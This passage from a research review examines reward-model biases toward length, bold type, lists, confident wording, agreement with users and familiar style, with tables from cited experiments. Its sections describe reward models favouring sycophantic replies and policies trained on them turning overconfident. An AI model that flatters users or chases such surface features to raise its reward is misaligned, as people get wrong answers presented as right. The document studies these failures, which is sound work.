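Formatting is easier to test in isolation than length, because researchers can remove bold type from an answer without removing any words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied seven patterns: length, bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". For each pattern except length, they took 200 chatbot answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it. A reward model or judge with no preference should favour the version with the pattern about 50% of the time. With 200 pairs, chance alone can move that figure by about seven percentage points in either direction.

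The following table gives the results for two judges and three reward models, with ties counted as half a win.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
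| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

The judges favoured every pattern, and a more detailed table in the same paper implies that GPT-4 Turbo preferred lists 71% of the time. All three reward models preferred bold type and scored exclamation marks lower, but they disagreed about the other patterns. FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, preferred the version without emojis 85% of the time. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately and combines them, was close to neutral on lists and emojis. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce other biases, preferred lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for FsfairX.

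These percentages measure how consistently a model prefers a pattern, not how strongly. A scalar reward model almost never gives two texts exactly the same score, so a difference of 0.001 counts as a full win. GPT-4 Turbo can rate a pair as a tie, and did so for about half of the list pairs. ArmoRM's 98% for bold type could therefore come from a tiny bonus that would rarely outweigh a factual error, or from a large one that often would.

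To see whether formatting can reverse a ranking, Zhang and colleagues looked for cases in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but switched to A once A had bold type. In one such case, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. Both answers reach the correct figure, 148.51 metres, but the researchers considered B more rigorous.

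This is good evidence that formatting can outweigh other qualities, but not that it can outweigh correctness, because both answers were correct. RM-Bench provides better evidence for that. The 2024 reward models it tested often scored a wrong answer above a correct one when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted, though RM-Bench does not fully separate the effects of length and formatting.

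People like some kinds of formatting too. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. A numbered list is often easier to read, but it doesn't make its items more likely to be true. A reward model can therefore predict readers' preference for lists well and still score a wrong answer too high because it contains one.

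### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many biased preference pairs it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example that contained the pattern from UltraFeedback, a public data set with labels from GPT-4. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a Llama-based reward model with 8 billion parameters on each mixture.

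| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The full data set had 71,600 pairs before the additions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. That was enough to raise the preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%. For lists, about 100 pairs (0.14%) produced most of the effect. When the researchers added both kinds of pair, the reward model developed both preferences, at 83% for bold and 80% for lists.

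The experiment makes the bias easy to learn. The two responses in each added pair differ only in the pattern, so the reward model can reduce its loss on that pair only by scoring the pattern higher. The researchers had also removed every other example of the pattern, so nothing in the remaining data counted against it. In ordinary preference data, some rejected answers also contain bold type or lists, so the same effect would probably require more biased pairs.

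Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who builds a preference data set. If 0.7% of the pairs are biased, a developer who inspects a random sample of 100 has about an even chance of seeing none of them (0.993^100 ≈ 0.50). The biased pairs also look harmless, since none contains an error of fact. Even the reward model trained on data without any bold type still preferred it slightly, at 57.5%, though that is barely outside the range expected from chance.

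### Familiar style

Language models have recognisable habits of phrasing, and many answers in preference data come from a few model families. A reward model could learn to give higher scores to a style that was common among the chosen answers. Fein and colleagues call this model-style sensitivity.

To measure it, they used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For an answer y to a prompt x, each language model m gives a probability P_m(y | x), and the researchers calculated

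s_m = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y).

Dividing by the number of bytes prevents long answers from looking less likely merely because they are long. But a high s_m can also mean that the answer is ordinary text that any language model would find likely. So the researchers subtracted the median value for the other nine models:

Δ_m = s_m − median of s over the other nine models.

An answer full of phrases typical of Qwen, for example, should be more likely under a Qwen model than under most of the panel, so Δ_m for that model will be positive. Fein and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between Δ_m and the reward for 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote in response to real users' prompts. If style did not affect the reward, the correlation should be close to zero.

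For each reward model, the average absolute correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12, and the older reward model was no worse than the newer ones. These correlations are weak. Squaring them suggests that style accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. Correlations for individual language models reached roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. The highest was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

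The results do not fit well with the idea that a reward model favours the style of the language model it was built from. The Skywork reward model built from Qwen3-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All five reward models had a clear positive correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including the three that were not built from a Qwen model. Shared training data, or something else the reward models have in common, seems a more likely explanation.

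The correlation could also reflect the quality of the answers. Good answers may be relatively more likely under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct than under weaker language models on the panel, and reward models should give good answers higher scores. Fein and colleagues repeated the analysis with different panels and different ways of normalising the likelihoods, and the correlations remained significant. Those checks rule out several technical explanations, but they do not hold the quality of the answers fixed. The analysis also has no labels for correctness, unlike the length experiment, so it cannot show how often a familiar style makes a wrong answer score above a correct one.

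A direct test would be to rewrite correct answers in the styles of different language models and compare each version's score with that of the same wrong answer. *DynaCF* (2026) proposes a similar measure for formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases. It removes these features from the chosen answer while keeping the content, and counts how often the rejected answer then scores higher.

### The order of the options

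The same five reward models are also sensitive to the order in which a question lists its possible answers. Fein and colleagues listed the options in the question, separated by commas, and moved the correct one from first to last. The reward models scored the same answers each time, so neither extra information nor better writing can explain a change in accuracy.

The older model was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the four newer ones generally did better when it came first. The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. For the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, moving the correct option changed accuracy by 24.3 points on school maths problems, by 1.8 points on MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), and not at all on a set of reasoning tasks. Conventional multiple-choice questions with lettered options gave similar results, with large differences between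 positions for the older model and smaller ones for most of the others.

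## When do confidence and agreement with the user outweigh correctness?

Confidence and agreement are harder cases than bold type or the order of the options, because they can carry some information about whether an answer is true. "I'm not entirely sure" ought to mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong, and a user who offers an opinion may well be right. A reward model should give these features some weight, but it can easily give them too much.

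### The order an unbiased reward model should give

Take a question with one correct and one wrong answer, and write each of them in two ways. The direct version reads "The answer is Canberra." The hedged version reads "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra." Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of answering the question should rank the four versions like this:

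r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct).

A hedge may prompt the reader to check an answer. This makes a correct answer slightly less useful, because checking it wastes time, and a wrong answer less harmful, because the reader may find the error. A reward model should still score a correct answer above a wrong one, however confident the wrong one sounds.

This order determines whether a policy gains anything by admitting doubt. Suppose the policy's answer is correct with probability p. Let a be the reward that a hedge costs when the answer is correct, and b the reward that it gains when the answer is wrong. Hedging then raises the expected reward when

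(1 − p) × b > p × a, or equivalently p < b / (a + b).

Suppose a reward model gives a direct correct answer 2, a hedged correct answer 1.5, a hedged wrong answer 0.5 and a direct wrong answer 0. Hedging then lowers the score of a correct answer by 0.5 and raises the score of a wrong one by 0.5, so it raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. If the reward model instead scores the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, hedging lowers the score whether the answer is right or wrong, so the policy scores higher by answering directly even when it is guessing.

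### Hedged answers against direct ones

Fein and colleagues ran this comparison on the five reward models from their length experiment, using four sets of multiple-choice questions: school maths from GSM8K, exam questions from MMLU, reasoning tasks from BigBench, and factual questions from PlausibleQA, whose wrong options look believable. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result on the four sets.

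| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 27–39% | 32–46% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 2–10% | 24–32% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 3–24% | 47–63% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 1–10% | 27–67% | 27.1 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 6–63% | 35–78% | 22.6 |

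Both middle columns should be close to 100%, but all five reward models generally scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. The only exception among the twenty combinations of model and question set is the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA, which favoured the hedged version 63% of the time.

The last column averages 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues write "22.6%" in their text, but their detailed results show that they mean points, so the relative loss is larger. The figures for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 imply that its average accuracy falls from about 73% to about 46%, a relative loss of more than a third. On school maths, this model scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one 73.5% of the time.

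The older model's accuracy drops the least, but it started low. Its figures imply an average accuracy of about 50% without any hedging, the same as guessing between two answers.

The Skywork Llama reward model's preference for direct over hedged answers barely depends on whether it can identify the correct answer. Fein and colleagues compared direct and hedged versions of the correct answer. On questions that the model ranked correctly without any hedging, it favoured the direct version 93–100% of the time, depending on the question set. On questions that it ranked wrongly, it did so 87–100% of the time. One possible defence of this preference is that the model can already tell that the answer is correct, which would make the hedge a flaw, but the preference should then weaken more on questions that the model gets wrong.

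On PlausibleQA, by contrast, the Allen Institute model favoured the direct version 84.6% of the time when it could identify the answer and only 23.5% when it couldn't. This is close to the ideal, so a scalar reward model can learn the right pattern for at least some questions. On school maths, though, the same model favoured the direct version over 99% of the time whether or not it could identify the answer.

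These results come from a single hedging phrase, "I'm not entirely sure", in very short answers. The phrase is odd in an answer to a school maths problem, and a more natural qualification, such as a note that historians disagree about a date, may lower the score less. The oddness could explain why a direct correct answer scores above a hedged correct one, but it is a poor reason for a direct wrong answer to score above both.

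### Confidence ratings

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of testing reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They had noticed that language models trained with PPO or DPO, when asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, gave ratings mostly near the top of the scale. The same models had given more varied ratings before that training. Leng and colleagues suspected that the reward caused the change.

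One experiment used preference pairs from the original RewardBench, with an added instruction that asked for a confidence rating after each answer. Random ratings were then appended to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. One example is a short reply on how to clean a car thoroughly, followed by "Confidence: 2."

They scored the answers with ArmoRM and with Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model trained with DPO. A DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model because it gives every answer an implicit score, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The score compares the answer's probability under the trained model, π, with its probability under the reference policy, π_ref.

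When two answers differed only in their rating, both models clearly favoured the one with the high rating. This is reasonable for chosen answers, but the models did the same for rejected ones. When Leng and colleagues gave the chosen answer a low rating and the rejected answer a high one, both models picked the rejected answer much more often than on the original pairs.

Some rejected answers in RewardBench are worse in tone or relevance rather than factually wrong. The test therefore shows that a number typed at the end of an answer can outweigh whatever made the answer worse, which is not always a factual error.

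Fein and colleagues tested the same idea with a clearer standard of correctness. They replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because some reward models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model picked the correct answer and which rating it scored highest after an answer. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high ratings on questions it gets right and lower ratings on questions it gets wrong.

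The best rank correlation between correctness and the preferred rating was 0.35, for the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The Allen Institute model reached 0.27 and the larger Qwen model 0.18, while the smallest Skywork model (0.07) and the older model (0.00) were close to zero. Even for the Llama version, correctness seems to account for only about 12% of the variation in the preferred rating (0.35 squared). A policy can therefore learn little from these rewards about when to claim confidence. A low correlation does not prove a bias towards "high", because a reward model that picked ratings erratically would also score near zero.

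### Does the policy become overconfident?

Leng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 policy with PPO and an ordinary reward model, and asked for a confidence rating in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, accuracy hardly changed (71.0% before training, 71.9% after), but calibration error rose from 0.19 to 0.27. When they ran PPO without asking for ratings, the error was 0.18, slightly lower than before training.

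The policy got 10.5% of school maths problems right when it had to answer without writing out any working, and its calibration error was 0.895. The two figures add up to 1, as happens when a model's stated confidence is 100% for every answer. The untrained version was nearly as bad, so training removed the little variation in confidence that was left.

Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a small Llama policy overconfident. When they trained the policy without the penalty, its stated confidence stayed at its starting level, even though the rewards came from the Skywork Llama model, which penalises hedging heavily in the tests above.

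The two experiments are compatible because ordinary prompts rarely ask for a statement of confidence, so a reward model has few chances to reward inflated confidence. Developers who train a model to state its confidence, perhaps hoping to make it more honest, are the most exposed to this bias.

### Sycophantic answers in 2023

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users, but researchers had already looked for a cause in the reward. The standard reference, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), examines the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot. Anthropic calls its reward models preference models.

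Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles too much causes arthritis. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The reward model scored three kinds of reply:

- a short correction, written by a person, that gives no further details;
- a fuller correction that explains why the user is wrong;
- a sycophantic reply that argues persuasively for the misconception.

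A language model wrote the second and third kinds. To make the sycophantic replies as persuasive as possible, the researchers sampled 4,096 for each misconception and used a related reward model to pick the best.

The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic reply above the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the fuller correction above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest group of misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

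The often-quoted 95% figure overstates the effect of agreement. A bare correction is shorter and less informative than a polished argument, so the reward model may have responded to the detail rather than the agreement. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but it also favours the sycophantic replies, because Sharma and colleagues describe selecting from 4,096 candidates only for those. The test is therefore a good model of what a policy might produce after heavy optimisation, but it does not reliably estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary pairs of replies.

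In a best-of-N test, a policy instructed to be sycophantic produced 4,096 replies to each misconception, and the Claude 2 reward model selected one. For the hardest group of misconceptions, the selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect selector that chose a truthful reply whenever one was available would still have ended up with a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because some sets contained no truthful reply. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic reply even though a truthful one was available.

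### What the human raters preferred

Sharma and colleagues then asked crowd workers to choose between the sycophantic reply and the fuller correction. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Vanity is an unlikely explanation for the workers' mistakes, because none of them had written the message that the sycophantic reply agreed with. A simpler explanation is that they couldn't tell which of two well-written replies was true. Sharma and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to remove sycophancy by collecting more feedback from non-experts.

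In a separate analysis of ordinary preference data, GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on 23 features, and a statistical model used those comparisons to predict which answers people chose. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

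*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) supports the more cautious reading. It examines three preference data sets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. On average, the chosen answers validated the user slightly more than the rejected ones, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between data sets. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Some of the preference for agreement that a reward model learns is therefore correct, but the same preference leads to errors when the user has the facts wrong.

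### Questions the reward model gets right unaided

Another weakness of the 2023 test is that a reward model might favour the sycophantic reply because it lacks the correct information, regardless of the user's view. Sharma and colleagues defined a misconception as hard if Claude 2 rated it as likely to be true, and a reward model with similar knowledge could make the same mistake. The hardest group includes the claim that Georgia grows more peaches than any other American state. California grows more, but a model could easily have absorbed the false claim from its training text. The group also includes the claim that the keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss, which is partly a matter of medical judgement.

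Fein and colleagues designed their test to rule out missing knowledge as the cause of wrong scores. They first gave each reward model the questions on their own and kept only those for which it scored the correct option highest. Then they added "I think the answer is" and one of the options to the user's message, and had the model score the answers again.

| Reward model | User names a wrong answer: model scores that answer highest | User names the correct answer: model scores that answer highest |
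|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The first column should be 0% and the second 100%. Even the most robust reward model gave the user's wrong answer the highest score on almost a quarter of the questions it had just got right.

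The restriction separates two faults that look identical in a finished chatbot. If a reward model has never learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, better data or a larger model might fix that. With the restriction in place, the reward model can already identify the correct fact, but its score still doesn't reflect it.

Suppose a reward model scores "Canberra" 0.9 above "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and adds 1.4 to the score of any answer that agrees with the user. If the user writes "I think the answer is Sydney", without giving a reason or source, Canberra's margin becomes 0.9 − 1.4 = −0.5, and the wrong answer scores higher. In this simplified example, agreement with a mistaken user reverses the ranking on every question where the reward model otherwise prefers the correct answer by less than 1.4.

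The Skywork Llama model scored the user's wrong answer highest on 51% of the school maths questions but only 12% of those in PlausibleQA. For the Allen Institute model, the figures were 76% and 27%. Maths may be worse because a reward model has to score a bare number without working through the problem, so it may well prefer the correct answer only slightly even before the user suggests a wrong one. Fein and colleagues do not report these margins, so this is a guess.

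The filter also lets through lucky guesses, since a reward model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time. This hardly matters for the stronger models, but the OpenAssistant model often performs at about chance level, so its 63.3% is weak evidence about facts that it could reliably identify.

The second column shows that the scores are unstable even when deference can't be the cause. When the user named the correct answer, the Skywork Llama model switched to a wrong one on 10.7% of the questions, although it had got all of them right without help. Some of the 30.8% in the first column may therefore reflect sensitivity to any change in the prompt, but probably not much, because random switches would be spread over all three wrong options, not just the one the user named.

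### When is it reasonable to defer to the user?

Users are sometimes right when the model is wrong, and they often have information the model lacks, such as which version of a program they have installed. Sharma and colleagues call the question of how far a model should defer to users "nuanced", even for experiments where deferring made its answers worse.

Whether a reward model should favour the answer a user names depends on how often users are right. Suppose the model's scores imply a 70% probability that answer A is correct and 10% for each of three others, and the user names one of those, B. If users who offer an opinion are right 60% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly, they are 4.5 times as likely to name B when B is correct as when A is. The odds in favour of A over B then fall from 7 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, so A should still score higher. If users are right 80% of the time,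 the factor is 12, and B should score higher.

A failure rate of 0% is a demanding standard because the users in this part of the test are always wrong and nothing in the prompt reveals that. A reward model that was only moderately confident in an answer and had learned that users are usually reliable would be right to defer to the user on some of these questions.

This excuses some of the failures, but not a rate of 76% on school maths. Anyone can check the answer to such a problem by working it out, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with one is unlikely to be a reliable source for the answer.

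The four newer reward models defer to the user more often when the user corrects a mistake than when the user introduces one. Fein and colleagues also tested questions that the reward model got wrong unaided, with the user naming the correct answer. Averaged over the four question sets, the Allen Institute model switched to the user's correct answer 82% of the time, whereas it switched to a wrong answer on 52% of the questions it had got right. The corresponding figures are 39% and 29% for the Skywork Llama model, and nearly equal for the smallest Skywork model, at 47% and 46%.

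### Can helpful agreement be separated from harmful agreement?

If harmful agreement had its own representation inside the reward model, developers could remove it and keep the rest. Fein and colleagues tried something close to this. They recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before the final score, for answers that agreed with the user and answers that disagreed. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction, removed the component along that direction from every answer's activations, and computed the scores again.

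Harmful agreement usually fell, but helpful agreement tended to fall further. For the larger Qwen model on BigBench, the harmful rate dropped from 36.5% to 16.0% and the helpful rate from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute model on MMLU, the harmful rate dropped from 50.0% to 36.2% and the helpful rate from 82.6% to 37.2%. On school maths, the same model got worse on both measures, with harmful agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement falling from 96.3% to 27.6%. The same technique removed most of the penalty on hedging, so the method can work.

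Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with signals that the reward model needs, but their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. They built the direction from both helpful and harmful agreement, so removing it was bound to affect both. A more selective method might do better, but it would need more than a single fixed correction for agreement. Helpful and harmful agreement differ only in whether the user is right, so a reward model can separate them only by checking the user's claim against its own estimate of the correct answer.

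## Why do reward models learn surface patterns instead of truth?

A reward model can score "Sydney" above "Canberra" as the capital of Australia for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The people who labelled its training pairs may have preferred wrong answers. The labels may have been right, but the model may have learned a cue that was easier to learn than the facts. Or the model may lack the information that Canberra is the capital.

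### What raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked ten kinds of error in the same answers. The researchers estimated that, of these errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most and factual errors lowered it much less.

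That estimate relies on the second group to find the factual errors. To test how well such workers find them, the researchers gave the chatbots hidden instructions that changed the tone or complexity of their answers. Crowd workers marked the errors again, and the researchers checked about 60 answers in each style themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
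|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

If the checked answers were typical, the workers found at most about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in assertive ones, but they may have found more than half in cautious ones. Their instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of about £13 an hour, so they probably spent around three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

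Complex wording did not hide errors in this way. The workers' error rate barely changed with complexity, and the researchers found fewer errors in complex answers than in simple ones.

The evidence that assertive answers contain more errors is weak, because the researchers knew what they were testing for and, with 60 answers per style, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The evidence that crowd workers miss most errors in assertive answers is much stronger, because the gap there is more than tenfold.

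Other studies support this, though they are not direct replications. Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, crowd workers judging sycophantic replies also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

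Checking improves labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators curate three similar sets of preference pairs and trained a reward model on each. The average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points over the starting model when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It rose by 1.1 points when they had notes on what a good answer to each prompt required, and by 3.2 points when they used search engines, language models and a strict checking procedure. Human judgement without tools added little, though the benchmarks cover more than factual accuracy.

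### A labeller who often misses the error

A small model shows when missed errors turn into a negative margin. Take pairs with one correct and one wrong answer. The labeller spots the error in a share q of them and chooses the correct answer. In the rest, the labeller picks the longer answer with probability p. When the wrong answer is the longer one,

share of labels for the wrong answer = (1 − q) × p.

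The wrong answer wins the majority if this exceeds one half. With q = 0.3 and p = 0.8, it gets 56% of the labels and the correct answer gets 44%. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly under the Bradley–Terry assumption has a margin of

log(0.44 / 0.56) ≈ −0.24.

Suppose a labeller always picks the correct answer when they spot the error in the wrong one, but picks the wrong answer 80% of the time when they miss it. They then have to spot the error in at least 37.5% of pairs to pick the correct answer at least half the time. If they pick the wrong answer 60% of the time when they miss the error, spotting it in about 17% of pairs is enough.

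The same labeller looks reliable on average. When the correct answer is the longer one, the labeller chooses it 86% of the time. If the correct answer is longer in half of the pairs, the labeller chooses it in 65% of all pairs. A developer who checks only overall accuracy will see that most labels are right, and may not notice that long wrong answers beat shorter correct ones more often than not.

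Random mistakes do less harm. If a labeller picks the wrong answer at random in 30% of pairs, the correct answer still gets 70% of the labels and a margin of +0.85. Such mistakes shrink the margin but reverse it only if they affect more than half of the labels. Collecting more labels also helps average them out.

When the wrong answer in a pair is long, collecting more labels from the biased labeller makes the majority vote less accurate. A single label on such a pair is right 44% of the time. If the labels are independent, a majority vote of 101 is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote of 1,001 is almost never right.

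*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined the OpenAssistant reward model on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. Even after training on these pairs, the model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of them. Some of those disagreements probably come from bad labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training on this data, but on only 34% of those where the reward model disagreed with it both times.

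So a reward model can ignore some bad labels if they don't fit the general pattern. But it may also be that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model share a bias and the human labels were right. Revel and colleagues have no independent standard to settle this.

### How a slight imbalance becomes a strong preference

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer answer was chosen in three open data sets. They then trained a reward model on each and measured the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

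| Data set | Source of the labels | Longer answer chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (open-ended questions) | People | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversations) | Instructions to write a better or worse answer | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The labels are only mildly imbalanced, but the correlations are strong. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, still cite these figures as an example of reward models amplifying a bias in their data. They also trained a newer reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with Skywork's 2024 preference data. It scored 87.6% on the easy split of RM-Bench, where the correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one, and 42.4% on the hard split, where the wrong answer is more elaborate.

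The two columns use different scales, which accounts for some of the apparent amplification. If length predicts the label 56% of the time, the best-fitting bonus for the longer answer is log(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24, which is small. But a correlation depends on how much the rest of the score varies. If length typically moves the score by 0.24 and everything else together moves it by 0.20, the correlation is

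0.24 / √(0.24² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.77.

A reward model can therefore follow length closely because it has learned little else. The WebGPT results fit this explanation. Always picking the longer answer would be right 55.7% of the time, and the trained reward model was right only 61.5% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were chosen equally often. On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared (−0.13), but accuracy fell to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On Stack it also disappeared, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above guessing, so this reward model had learned something besides length. On RLCD the correlation was still 0.62, so the imbalance in the labels can't be the whole cause.

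In the labeller model above, if the correct answer is longer in half of the pairs, the labeller chooses the longer answer in a share q/2 + (1 − q)p of them. If that share is 60%, a long wrong answer wins the majority of labels only when the labeller spots fewer than 20% of errors. Crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues spotted errors at close to that rate in ordinary answers and well below it in assertive ones. The comparison is rough because in many real preference pairs both answers are correct or both are wrong.

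### Why training favours easy cues

A reward model can learn surface patterns even when its training labels are correct. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes this failure as shortcut learning, a term from image classification, where a model may recognise an object by its usual background. In preference data, the chosen answers have the qualities people want, but they may also tend to be longer or more agreeable, and a reward model can lower its training loss by learning either those qualities or the surface features. If it relies on a surface feature, it does well on test pairs from the same source but much worse on pairs where that feature no longer correlates with the label.

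The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why reward models often learn surface features instead of truth. Each training pair pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's with a force of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen answer's current score minus the rejected one's. Suppose every label is correct, and the correct answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. All gaps start at zero, so every pair pushes with a force of 0.5. Scoring longer answers higher helps with four out of five pairs, whatever the question, while learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia helps with only a handful.

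If the longer answer is preferred in 80% of training pairs and the reward model learns this rule first, it fits the rule best by scoring longer answers 1.39 higher. The training gradient on the score difference is then only 0.2 for pairs that follow the rule, so they do much less to teach the model any facts. The gradient is 0.8 for pairs that break the rule, but each of these may concern a different fact, and the model can memorise them without learning anything that helps with a new question.

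Researchers who work on robots and games use the term "causal confusion" for a related problem, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the true cause of a label. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens in reward learning. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

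Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether reward models learn surface patterns even when the labels are correct. They simulated three robot tasks and used a known "true" reward to label the better of two movements. After training on 52,326 pairs per task, the reward models agreed with the label on 93% to 98% of new pairs. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

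| Task | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots above the successful ones. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost all the training examples, so moving it towards the back of the head nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

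The experiment proves that correct labels and high test accuracy do not guarantee a correct reward. We cannot infer from it how often this happens with language, where a reward model starts from a language model that already contains many facts and doesn't have to learn them from preference pairs.

Singhal and colleagues looked for a similar process in language reward models by following individual pairs through training. For most pairs, the predicted gap between the two answers' scores stayed near zero. When the gap became large, the model usually favored the longer answer, and it nearly always did so when its preference contradicted the label. They suggest that the model learns to favor length from a small set of easy pairs that dominates training.

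However, any reward model that relies on length would produce this pattern, regardless of where it learned to do so. A better test is to remove the easy pairs. When the researchers retrained on roughly the half of the data with the smallest gaps, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Easy pairs therefore seem to explain only part of the length bias.

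### Why more of the same data does not help

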